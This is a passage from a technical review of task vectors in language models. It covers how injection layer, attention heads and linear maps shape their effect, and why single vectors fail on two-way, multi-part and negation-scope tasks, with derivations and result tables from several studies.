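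The curves are good evidence against a plain offset, but they don't rule out linear processing. Suppose each later layer $k$ transforms the vector by a fixed matrix $A_k$. Injecting $v$ after layer $\ell$ then changes the final hidden state by

$$\Delta h_L = W_\ell\, v, \qquad W_\ell = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_{\ell+1}$$

The plain offset is the special case in which every $A_k$ leaves $v$ unchanged. Otherwise, the effect can depend on the injection layer even though every step is linear. A vector that works at layer 9 may fail at layer 25 because too few layers remain to convert it into a form that affects the output.

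Injection strength could also contribute to the fall. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length changes a late state proportionally less. Todd and colleagues used the same strength for every layer.

### Vectors trained for each layer

Testing what late layers can use requires vectors made for those layers. Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. These learned task vectors were more accurate than both kinds of extracted vector at every layer, with the largest gap in the late layers. When injected at early layers, they were at least as accurate as the model given eight demonstrations, which scored just under 80%. Their accuracy still declined with depth but did not collapse.

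Extracted vectors fail at late layers, but other vectors work at the same layers, so the failure is at least partly due to the extracted vectors. Yang and colleagues take the other vectors' success as evidence against a critical depth beyond which the model can't use an injected vector.

It is less certain that this holds for every task, because the layer-by-layer results are averages over seven datasets. Four of these are classification tasks with two to six possible labels. A late vector that scored 80% on those four and zero on the other three (capitals, capitalization and antonyms) would still average 46%. So tasks that require the model to look up a different answer for each query could still have a depth limit.

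A vector added at the last layer can affect the output in only a few ways. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning and found that one added at the last layer worked largely by making particular tokens more likely. Removing that vector and starting the answer with the token it promoted most recovered a substantial part of its benefit.

### Other positions and repeated injections

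Yang and colleagues also varied the position and number of injections. The table gives average accuracy on the seven datasets for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Where the vectors go | Learned | Hidden-state | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 83.5% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 78.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 86.4% | 18.0% | 31.9% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 82.4% | 19.2% | 6.1% |
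| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 51.4% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations in the prompt | 84.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% |

The paper reports 82.4% for the last token at every fourth layer in one place but 86.4% in its separate comparison of layer spacings, so it isn't clear whether adding positions or adding layers helps more.

The model computes its answer from the last token, so if the vector is added at the fourth token and the prompt is longer than that, attention heads after layer 16 must carry the vector's effect to the last token. This works less well in some models. In Qwen2.5 32B, accuracy fell from 75.6% when the vector was added at the last token to 36.0% when it was added at the fourth.

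The extracted vectors' scores below 3% are weaker evidence than they look. Yang and colleagues took these vectors from the matching position in a prompt with demonstrations. They probably counted from the start of the prompt, in which case the fourth token is inside the first demonstration, too early for its hidden state to contain much about the task. A fairer comparison would take the vector from the last token, as usual, and inject it at the fourth.

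The function vector is at a similar disadvantage in the test with several layers. Yang and colleagues injected a full copy of it at every fourth layer, and because the copies add up, the total may have been too strong. The learned vectors, by contrast, were trained together for each arrangement.

### What the vector adds to a later attention head

The mechanism starts with a short calculation. Let $h_j$ be the hidden state of token $j$ and $c_j$ the weight that an attention head gives it when computing its output at the last token, $N$. With $W_V$ and $W_O$ as the head's value and output matrices, the output is

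$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

If we add $\theta$ to the last token's hidden state and keep the attention weights fixed, only the last term changes:

$$a' = a + c_N\, W_O W_V\, \theta$$

So each head adds its own transformed copy of the vector $\theta$, scaled by how much the last token attends to itself. This happens in every later layer because $\theta$ stays in the running sum.

The calculation leaves out two things. The model normalizes hidden states before attention, so the vector's contribution also depends on the state it joins. And the injection can change the attention weights. The head sets them by comparing $W_Q h_N$ with $W_K h_j$, and for every earlier token $j$ the injection adds

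$$\frac{(W_Q \theta)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

to the score, where $d$ is the length of the compared vectors. If the addition is the same for every token, the weights stay as they were, because only differences between scores matter. Otherwise the head looks somewhere else. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering vectors often do move attention away from the tokens that received most of it, and that they do so more at higher strengths.

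How much this matters probably depends on the behaviour. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Holding all attention weights at their values from the run without injection reduced the effect by only 8.83% across three models. However, they added their vectors at every token. As *Small Vectors, Big Effects* derives, the contribution in that case doesn't depend on the attention weights at all, because they add up to one:

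$$\sum_j c_j W_O W_V (h_j + \theta) = \sum_j c_j W_O W_V h_j + W_O W_V \theta$$

A task vector added only at the last token doesn't have this property. Also, unlike the capital-city task, refusal doesn't require finding a particular word in the prompt.

### Testing the path through attention heads

To test whether the transformed copies explain the vector's effect, Yang and colleagues added them up over all heads after the injection layer:

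$$\hat\theta = \sum_{\text{later heads}} W_O W_V\, \theta$$

They rescaled $\hat\theta$ to the length of $\theta$ and injected it in place of $\theta$ at the original layer. They also added $\theta$ itself at the final layer to restore its direct effect on the output, but this made practically no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reconstruction restored much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in four of seven other models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B.

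This is indirect evidence for the path. The sum counts every head equally, regardless of its attention weight, and adds the outputs of all later layers at one earlier layer. The remaining layers then process $\hat\theta$ again. So a success shows that the transformed vector is a good task vector, but doesn't directly show that the original one works through these terms. Adding each layer's share at its own layer follows the derivation more closely but gave lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of scaling the shares correctly, since hidden states differ so much in size between layers.

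They tried the same reconstruction with feed-forward blocks, running each later block on $\theta$ alone and summing the outputs. This recovered far less than the attention reconstruction, and adding it to the attention reconstruction didn't improve it. They conclude that feed-forward blocks don't account for the missing part.

I don't think that follows. A feed-forward block is nonlinear, so its output for $\theta$ alone can be very different from the change $\theta$ makes to its output when the hidden state also contains the query. For example, if a unit outputs $\max(0, z - 1)$, and the task vector and the query "France" each contribute 0.8 to $z$, either one alone produces zero, but together they produce 0.6. A block made of such units could be essential for the capitals task and still contribute nothing to this reconstruction.

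The removal test gave more consistent results. Yang and colleagues scored each attention head after the injection layer by multiplying the size of its output by how sensitive the correct answer's probability was to that output. In all eight models, setting the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero reduced accuracy far more than doing the same to a random 10%. The vector's success therefore depends on these heads, but they may not all use the vector, since some may be necessary for any correct answer, even without an injected vector.

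The attention patterns of these heads do support the derivation. Randomly chosen heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is common in heads that have little effect. The important heads attended more to the final tokens, where the vector is, which makes $c_N$ larger. Many of the important heads were in the layers just after the injection, and five of the eight models had a second cluster of them near the last layer.

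### Rotation and stretch

Yang and colleagues then examined the combined effect of all later layers, using the film reviews in SST-2. A vector injected at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B changed the logit-lens readings only after several more layers. A vector injected at layer 24 immediately moved the hidden state towards the words "positive" and "negative". They repeated the injection at every second layer and found that the switch between the two patterns occurred at layers 18 to 20. Hidden states also begin to align with the label words at about that depth when the model is given ordinary demonstrations.

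To describe the whole process, they fitted one matrix $W$ for each injection layer, so that

$$W\theta \approx h_L^{\text{injected}} - h_L^{\text{not injected}}$$

The fitting procedure added random noise to $\theta$. Otherwise, every sample would have the same input, and the fit could learn only what happens to the single direction $\theta$.

If the linear description is right, the vector raises the logit of a label (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by $u^\top W \theta$, where $u$ is the label's row in the output matrix. This gives a recipe for building a new vector:

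$$\theta_{\text{new}} \propto W^\top (u_{\text{positive}} + u_{\text{negative}})$$

This vector should raise the combined logits of the two labels as much as any vector of its length can. It did about as well as the original learned vector at most layers when injected into the real model. The result held in the other models, except at a few layers.

Any square matrix can be written as $W = Q\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks a vector along perpendicular directions and $Q$ rotates the result (possibly with a reflection). For a small example, let the vertical axis be the direction that raises both labels, and let the horizontal axis be a direction with no immediate effect on the output:

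- The early vector is (1, 0). Later layers stretch it to (3, 0) and then rotate it by 90 degrees to (0, 3).
- The late vector is (0, 1). The remaining layers only stretch it, to (0, 3).

Early and late vectors both end up making the label words more likely, although an early vector has no component in the direction of those words when it is injected. In the measurements, applying only the rotation $Q$ to an early vector brought it much closer to the label words, and the logit lens then decoded it to words related to the task. The angle between $\theta$ and $Q\theta$ shrank steadily with depth, so late vectors changed mostly in length. The rotation would also explain why the logit lens decodes early vectors to nonsense and why a vector extracted for one depth can fail at another.

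The estimate of the rotation $Q$ is less reliable than the estimate of the vector's overall effect, $W\theta$. The fit apparently used at most 1,000 prompts for a matrix with about 16.8 million entries. The paper proves a bound on the reconstruction error, but the bound requires a number of samples that grows with the dimension of the hidden state, here 4,096. Every sample contains $\theta$, so the data should determine $W\theta$ fairly well, but $Q$ depends on the whole matrix, including directions that the samples barely cover.

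### The same push for every query

A fixed linear effect has an important limitation. If $z_y(x)$ is the logit of answer $y$ for query $x$ without injection, then with injection it is

$$z_y(x) + b_y, \qquad b_y = u_y^\top W\theta$$

apart from the model's final normalization, which doesn't change the order of the answers. The push $b_y$ can differ between answers, but it is the same for every query. It can raise both "positive" and "negative" above all other words, but anything that distinguishes a good review from a bad one must come from $z_y(x)$. In this invented example, the vector adds 6 to both labels:

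| Run (invented logits) | "positive" | "negative" | Best other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good review, no injection | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Good review, injection | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Bad review, no injection | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bad review, injection | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Accuracy rises from zero to 100%, even though the vector contains nothing about either review. The model had already classified the sentiment, so the vector only had to limit its output to the two labels. The reconstructed vector's strong performance suggests that something similar happens on SST-2.

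*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that attention heads divide the work in a similar way when the prompt contains demonstrations. Some heads keep the hidden state close to the directions of the allowed labels. Others turn it towards the correct label and away from the wrong ones. Averaging the second group's outputs over many prompts with different correct labels should cancel out much of what separates the labels, so a constant vector is better suited to keeping the hidden state near the allowed labels than to selecting the correct one.

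SST-2 suits the linear account because it has only two labels and the model can judge sentiment without being told to. Training can also easily make the correct label likely by making both labels more likely. A vector extracted from demonstrations of another task may not work the same way.

### Antonyms and days of the week

With antonyms, the account makes a demand that researchers could check. Suppose one vector leads from "big" to "small" and from "small" to "big", and consider only the choice between the opposite and a repetition of the query:

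$$z_{\text{small}}(\text{big}) + b_{\text{small}} > z_{\text{big}}(\text{big}) + b_{\text{big}}$$
$$z_{\text{big}}(\text{small}) + b_{\text{big}} > z_{\text{small}}(\text{small}) + b_{\text{small}}$$

Adding the two lines cancels the vector's contribution:

$$z_{\text{small}}(\text{big}) + z_{\text{big}}(\text{small}) > z_{\text{big}}(\text{big}) + z_{\text{small}}(\text{small})$$

So the model would have to favour opposites over repetitions, on average over the pair, without the vector. That may be true on some prompts, but GPT-J tends to repeat a bare query, as it did with "Sunday". If the inequality fails for a pair and adding the vector still produces the opposite in both directions, the vector's effect must depend on the query.

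The vectors for the next and previous item in a series lead to a stronger result. Let $d_y$ be the push that the "next" vector gives to day $y$ minus the push that the "previous" vector gives it. For the query "Sunday", the first vector must put Monday above Saturday and the second must do the reverse, so $d_{\text{Mon}} > d_{\text{Sat}}$. The query "Tuesday" likewise requires $d_{\text{Wed}} > d_{\text{Mon}}$. Going through all seven queries gives

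$$d_{\text{Sat}} < d_{\text{Mon}} < d_{\text{Wed}} < d_{\text{Fri}} < d_{\text{Sun}} < d_{\text{Tue}} < d_{\text{Thu}} < d_{\text{Sat}}$$

which is impossible. If both vectors work for every day of the week at the same layer, then at least one of them has an effect that varies with the query. Todd and colleagues' conclusion would then be right for such tasks, although their accuracy curves alone don't establish it.

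### Where the right capital comes from

Naming a country's capital is harder to classify, because raising the same set of answers for every query might be enough. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall as largely additive. Some attention heads respond to the subject and promote many facts about it, while others respond to the relation and promote many possible answers of the right kind. The correct answer scores highest because both groups promote it. On this view, the task vector could do the work of the relation heads. The query "France" would raise the scores of "Paris", "French" and "Europe", the vector would raise the scores of all capitals, and only "Paris" would be raised by both.

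This fits the finding that the capital-city vector, unlike the antonym vector, still worked fairly well when rebuilt from its top words. It would require "Paris" to outrank the other capitals before the injection, though not to be among the model's most likely words overall. Yang and colleagues fitted the linear map only for sentiment, so their analysis doesn't show whether "Paris" does outrank the other capitals at that point.

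Other studies describe a process closer to a lookup. In Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's account, the last token's hidden state first represents the country, as the argument of a function, and a later update makes it represent the capital. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) summarizes this as a feed-forward block applying "get_capital" to "Poland" to produce "Warsaw". When the prompt already contains the capital, the pattern disappears, presumably because the model can copy the answer. A vector that triggered this update would have a different effect for each country.

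Attention heads can also look up the capital. In GPT-2 Small, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads that pass the country's name to the last token. One of them can convert the name into the capital as it does so. When the researchers applied that head's value and output matrices to the country's representation, correct capitals appeared among the top five words. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that early feed-forward blocks build up information at the country's token, and that heads in layers 14 to 21 then attend to that token and extract the capital.

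Those models were given sentences such as "The capital of France is", with no injected vector. But if a task vector uses the same heads, it may work by directing their attention to "France", a change in attention weights that the fixed-weight derivation leaves out. The vector's effect would then also depend on the query, since the same shift in attention would retrieve "Paris" in one prompt and "Rome" in another. The gap that Nadaf found between the best injection layer and the first readable answer is compatible with either a lookup or a slow rotation. But a lookup through attention would limit how late the vector could be added for capitals, because after the last head that can retrieve "Paris" has run, a constant vector could still promote capitals in general but could not retrieve the right one.

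## Which tasks can a single vector not induce, and why?

Single vectors have failed most clearly on tasks that require mapping in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter (a to A and A to a), and on tasks whose answers have several parts. A proof about simplified transformers predicts the first failure, but it also predicts failure on some tasks where task vectors succeed.

### Two-way tasks

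Dong and colleagues built these tasks by mixing a task with its inverse in one prompt. In "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the right answer is "d". If the query were "e", the right answer would be "E". The query determines which direction applies, so each query has only one right answer.

They expected single vectors to fail here because of their conjecture that an injected vector acts as a single demonstration. The linear transformers they analyse estimate the map from inputs to outputs by adding up one matrix per demonstration:

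$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat y = W' x_{\text{query}}$$

Each matrix $y_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of $y_i$. The sum over $n$ demonstrations can have rank up to $n$. But if the injected vector is the prompt's only demonstration, the sum has only one term, so $W'$ has rank one no matter how many demonstrations were used to compute the vector.

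A rank-one matrix can be written as $W = uv^\top$. Suppose it has to turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$, and neither is zero:

$$y = Wx = (v \cdot x)\,u, \qquad x = Wy = (v \cdot y)\,u$$

Both vectors are multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

$$x = Wy = c\,Wx = c\,y = c^2 x$$

so $c^2 = 1$. Either $y = x$, which is copying, or $y = -x$, which is negation. Dong and colleagues' proposition says that a rank-one matrix can reverse a pair in no other case.

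For a small example, let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1). Two separate demonstrations, "a → A" and "A → a", add up to a matrix that swaps the letters:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If we blend the demonstrations first, the input is (1, 1) and the output is (1, 1), which gives a matrix of four ones. This matrix sends "a" to (1, 1), which is a tie between "A" and "a".

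### The test on Llama 7B

Dong and colleagues then tested hidden-state task vectors on two-way tasks in Llama 7B, with ten demonstrations per prompt. The column for single directions shows the vector's accuracy averaged over each task and its inverse.

| Task | Vector, single directions | Demonstrations, two-way | Vector, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 77% | 54% | 35% |
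| English and Italian | 76% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 82% | 64% | 43% |
| Verb and "-ing" form | 96% | 80% | 41% |
| Verb and past tense | 94% | 52% | 33% |
| Verb and past participle | 74% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 84% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | not applicable | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | not applicable | 83% | 73% |

The case task gives the clearest contrast. The model switches case perfectly when given the demonstrations, and the vector works well for either direction alone, but accuracy with the vector is only 55% when the directions are mixed. Dong and colleagues report that when the model is wrong, it usually produces the right letter in the wrong case. The "-ing" task is the next best evidence, with accuracy dropping from 80% to 41%.

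The other verb tasks and the translation tasks are weaker evidence of a vector's limits, because accuracy with demonstrations is only 52 to 70%. If the model can barely work out the task from ten examples, a vector made from those examples carries little information about it. Even so, the vector kept only 60 to 67% of the few-shot accuracy on these five tasks, compared with 88% on antonyms.

### Does the proof explain the failure?

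The pattern in the table fits the prediction, since a single vector still works for only two tasks, copying and antonyms. Dong and colleagues identify these with the two exceptions, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. But the proof is about transformers with linear attention. They apply it to Llama because its attention shows a similar flow of information, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

Taken literally, the argument also rules out tasks that the vector can induce. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of one vector, so it can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless the vectors for "A" and "B" lie on the same line. Ordinary capitalization should therefore fail, yet the vector scored 91% on it. Copying a whole alphabet should also fail, because a matrix that copies many independent vectors must have a high rank. The proposition allows a single letter to be copied, but the vector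 copied letters from the whole alphabet with 98% accuracy.

Antonyms don't fit $y = -x$ well either. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so their word vectors are usually fairly close together. Even if every pair were an exact negation, a single rank-one matrix could map every word to its opposite only if all the vectors lay on one line.

Llama can avoid these limits because it doesn't need to build the map from the prompt. Its weights already relate "a" to "A", so the vector only has to select that relation. The linear models, however, have to infer a new random matrix $W$ from each prompt alone. So the experiment is good evidence that this kind of vector fails on case switching, but the rank of $W'$ probably isn't the reason.

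Dong and colleagues have since made the conjecture less specific. In the version published at a 2026 conference, they call it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations", and the abstract no longer mentions a linear combination. The rank-one argument doesn't depend on that detail, because it requires only that the vector act as one demonstration.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

Another explanation starts from how models respond to prompts that mix demonstrations of several tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and GPT-3.5 prompts with 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks, in random order. One prompt contained additions with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83 →". In another, the demonstrations gave a country's capital, its continent, or its name in capital letters.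 Any of these answers would be reasonable, since the query doesn't show which task to perform.

In each of the four sets of tasks, every model gave appreciable probability to the right answers of at least two tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition, and describe it roughly as

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_t P(\text{output} \mid t, \text{prompt})\, P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

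where $t$ ranges over the tasks. The probabilities often didn't match the equal shares of the demonstrations. GPT-3.5, for example, strongly favoured naming the capital, and in a set on the first and last letters of words, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter.

The match was much closer in a small GPT-2-style model that they trained from scratch. Each task was to output the character at a particular position in an eight-character string, and each training prompt demonstrated only one task. When they gave the model equal numbers of demonstrations for the second and sixth characters, it assigned each answer a probability of about one half. The probabilities tracked the mixture as they varied it. So a model can divide its output between tasks without having trained on mixed prompts.

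Xiong and colleagues also reproduced the effect by injection. They took task vectors for the separate tasks and combined them with weights that add up to one:

$$v = \sum_t \lambda_t v_t, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \lambda_t = 1$$

This suggests a simple explanation for the failure on two-way tasks. A prompt with both directions of the case task may produce a vector that is partly "make it upper case" and partly "make it lower case". *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* makes this plausible, at least for function vectors, since it found that they are close to a weighted sum of one vector per demonstration. Dong and colleagues point out that their tasks differ from superposition because every query has one correct answer. A blend would fail on such tasks because the weight on each task has to depend on the query, but the weights are fixed when the vector is made, before the real query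 arrives.

If the injected model chose a direction at random for each query, it should score about half the vector's average accuracy on the single directions. For the eight tasks with separate directions, that is 37 to 48%. The actual scores were 33 to 55%, each within 14 points of its prediction. This rough agreement doesn't prove that the model chooses at random, but it holds for the translation and verb tasks as well as the case task.

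On this view, a single vector can induce the antonym task because one instruction, "give the opposite", applies to both "hot" and "cold", and ordinary text contains pairs of opposites in both orders. "Switch the case" would also work in both directions, but models may have had fewer chances to learn it as one operation.

The dummy query at the end of the extraction prompt could also produce these scores. If it is "D", the arrow's hidden state may already encode an instruction to produce a lower-case letter, which is right for the real query "F" but wrong for "f". Scoring upper-case and lower-case queries separately would distinguish between the two explanations. A blended vector should do about equally well on both, whereas a vector that encodes the dummy query's case change should do well on one and badly on the other.

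Training a vector to switch case would be another test. If gradient descent found one that worked, the problem would lie in the extraction. Yang and colleagues trained vectors for antonyms, but not for switching case or any other two-way task in the table, so it remains open whether any single vector could switch case.

### Injecting several vectors

If one vector is worth one demonstration, several vectors should be worth more. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama 13B on prompts that still had demonstrations. For a prompt with $N$ demonstrations, they extracted $N + 1$ vectors from as many separate prompts and put one at every arrow, including the arrow after the query. They compared this with the usual single injection at the last arrow. Accuracy on the two-way tasks was as follows:

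| Demonstrations in the prompt | No injection | One vector | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | same as one vector |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, while the standard deviations between trials range from 0.8 to 2.2 points. The gain is small but probably real, since it appears in all four rows. Including four demonstrations in the prompt raises accuracy far more, from 50.7% to 70.4% with a single vector.

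The extra vectors helped even less on the other kinds of task. They improved on the single vector at every number of demonstrations for knowledge tasks and for tasks on letters and lists, but in only one of four comparisons each for translation and word forms. If a lack of rank were the main obstacle, two or more vectors should help a lot with the two-way tasks, because the swap matrix in the example needs only rank two. But extra vectors would add little if every vector blends the directions in the same way.

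### A test on 3,096 tasks

Most earlier studies of task vectors used fewer than 20 tasks, all with clear, checkable answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) used 3,096 tasks, ranging from classifying topics to rewriting sentences as hyperbole. They started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with examples written by an older OpenAI model, and had another language model discard instructions that could not yield at least 30 different inputs with checkable outputs. Two Qwen models then wrote at least 30 input–output pairs for each remaining instruction.

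Tikhonov and colleagues used the replacement method in Llama 3 8B, with seven demonstrations per prompt and no instruction. Many tasks have more than one good answer, so a language model scored each output from 0 to 10, once for format and once for correctness. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the vector worked best at layer 15 of 32; earlier studies also found a peak at intermediate layers. Even at layer 15, the average correctness score was below 3.

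The average combines tasks that behave very differently. Tasks that begin with "classify", "convert" or "analyze" improved markedly at layer 15, while those that begin with "edit" or "describe" scored about the same at every layer. These examples show successes and failures:

| Task and input | With the task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a topic: "World Cup football results" | "Sports" | "Sports" |
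| Make a sentence imperative: "It's crucial to save water." | "Save water." | "Save water." |
| Categorize items: "Banana, Pen, Shark" | The same three items, listed in several orders | Each item with its category, such as "Fruit" |
| Label the parts of speech: "We love to travel in the summer." | The sentence, unchanged | The sentence with a label after each word |

A single vector succeeded on tasks where one operation produces the whole answer, and failed on tasks where the model has to apply an operation to each item in turn and arrange the results in a particular layout.

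Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest the model may have had the information that it should choose a class, but not what each class stood for. That fits the evidence that many vectors contain information about the set of outputs. But the marking scheme alone would produce some of the gap, because even a wrong label gets a high format mark.

The study covers many tasks, but it tested only one model and one kind of vector, and used layer 15 for everything after the first search. Some of the failures may therefore be due to how the vectors were extracted. For example, Saglam and colleagues found that existing task vectors did poorly when the demonstrations were inputs and outputs of numerical functions, while their own vectors, with a learned weight for each attention head, did well on both numerical and text tasks.

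### Answers with several parts

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks fail because the model uses a different vector for each part. To test this, they made up descriptions of cars and had the model convert each one into a short record in JSON, a standard data format:

`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

The demonstrations always gave the same three keys in the same order. The researchers then removed the demonstrations. As the model wrote each token, they replaced its layer 15 hidden state with the state of one token from the record in the last demonstration. They tried every token of that record at every step.

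In one example, the new car was gray and the demonstration's car was green. Replacing the state just before the new car's colour with the state from just before "green" made the language model write "gray". States from just before the demonstration's city and car model didn't work, although all three came from the same punctuation token. So the language model had different states for "fill in the colour", "fill in the city" and "fill in the car model" at identical tokens.

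They repeated the test with 100 pairs of prompts and new descriptions. The table compares the average probability of the right token in three conditions. This probability was presumably measured with the earlier part of the record already correct, since the city's probability could hardly be so high otherwise.

| Token to predict | No injection | One vector, at the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
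|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The car's colour | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

A single vector added at the arrow made practically no difference. The matching vectors raised every probability, even for the city and model, which are already fairly predictable from the preceding text.

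The results for the three keys are weaker evidence than those for the values. The state just before "color" in the demonstration already predicts "color", so replacing the new state with it may just copy the answer. The demonstration's car had a different colour, city and model, so a vector taken from before "green" can't simply contain the new car's "red".

Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that important information about a composite task can be missing from any one vector. Their experiment shows only that it was missing from the arrow's hidden state at layer 15, or at least that later tokens didn't use it. This makes sense because a model needs all the task information at the arrow when the answer is one word. When the answer is a record, the model only has to produce the opening bracket at the arrow, and it can attend to the demonstrations again at each later token. It therefore doesn't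 need to gather all the instructions in one place, and a vector extracted from the arrow's state would not contain them all. A vector trained on complete records might still work, but the experiment did not include one.

### Negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto compared two tasks on sentences from online reviews. In one, the model copies the negating word. In the other, the negating word is already marked, and the model has to find its scope, the part of the sentence that the negation affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope runs from "not" to "often".

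Injecting a vector recovered 80 to 90% of few-shot successes when the task was to copy the negating word. When the task was to find the negation's scope, it recovered only 0 to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the form of the answer. Vectors that replaced the hidden state generally did better here than function vectors.

The accuracy with ten demonstrations, before any injection, helps to interpret these figures. Yanaka and Yamamoto also give the score of a simple rule for each task:

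| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% (always answer "not") |
| Write out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% (the negating word and all that follows) |
| Repeat the sentence with the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% (same rule) |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% (last word of the sentence) |
| Mark each token as inside or outside the scope | 0% | 0% | 55.7% (same rule as for writing out) |

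Neither model copied the negating word more accurately than a rule that always answers "not". A vector that just made "not" more likely could therefore succeed on many of these queries, so the high recovery doesn't show that the vector contains an instruction to find the negation. Copying the negating word may also be an easier task than producing antonyms, despite the similar scores.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the model may find it hard to recognise scope as a task because it involves extracting several tokens, or that it may not learn the concept of scope from the examples. Length can't be the only difficulty, because both models also did badly at giving only the last word, even with demonstrations. But with demonstrations Qwen3 wrote out the scope correctly for 76% of sentences, well above the simple rule's score, so it did learn something from them that the injected vectors did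 not fully convey.

### Adding and subtracting task vectors

If the arrow doesn't hold a vector for a complex task, a researcher might still build one from the vectors of simpler tasks. The method that Todd and colleagues used for lists of words relies on a task vector being the sum of a part that selects an item, $s$, and a part that transforms it, $f$. For the capital of the last country in a list, the calculation is

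$$
\begin{aligned}
&\underbrace{(s_{\text{last}} + f_{\text{copy}})}_{\text{Last-Copy}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{first}} + f_{\text{capital}})}_{\text{First-Capital}} - \underbrace{(s_{\text{first}} + f_{\text{copy}})}_{\text{First-Copy}} \\
&\qquad = s_{\text{last}} + f_{\text{capital}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The subtraction cancels the parts for "first" and "copy". Without it, the sum of Last-Copy and First-Capital would contain instructions to use both items and perform both operations.

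Todd and colleagues tried this for eight tasks on the last word of a list in GPT-J. They scored all available queries, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations:

| Operation on the last word | Ten demonstrations | Extracted function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capitalized first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalize the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
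| Name the company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector outperforms the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, though the difference on plurals is negligible. It also beats ten demonstrations on three tasks. GPT-J can evidently find the last country and name a capital, so its trouble with the full task must come partly from having to infer from the examples that it should do both. The combined vector avoids that step because its components come from simpler tasks.

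With the combined vector for antonyms, GPT-J answers 7% of queries correctly, compared with 25% when it is given demonstrations. The vector thus recovers about 30% of few-shot accuracy, roughly the same fraction as for past tenses and plurals. The fraction for French is lower, at 13%.

How well function vectors combine seems to depend on how well each one works alone. On single words, GPT-J's vectors for capitals and capitalization, which combine well, worked much better than those for antonyms, French, past tenses and plurals, which combine badly. Weak vectors for these four operations would explain the bad combinations even if the addition itself works, but six tasks are too few to rule out other reasons.

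Trained vectors can work without any subtraction, as when Yang and colleagues added their French and feminine vectors to get "actrice" from "actor". They connect this success to the outputs of the two tasks. If one vector makes French words more likely and the other makes feminine words more likely, a word that is both gets a larger total increase. That mechanism is simpler than combining two instructions, and it wouldn't help with a task such as "last capital", where selecting the last item doesn't affect what kind of word the output is.

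The idea also extends to models that process images. In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) built visual reasoning tasks out of clearly defined subtasks and found that the vector for a complex task was approximately the sum of the vectors for its parts. One vector was useless for the car records, perhaps because the model needs the parts of that task at different times. The colour and city of a car belong to different tokens, whereas finding the last country and naming its capital both contribute to the same next word, so the instructions for both have to be present at the same token.

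### Answers of many tokens

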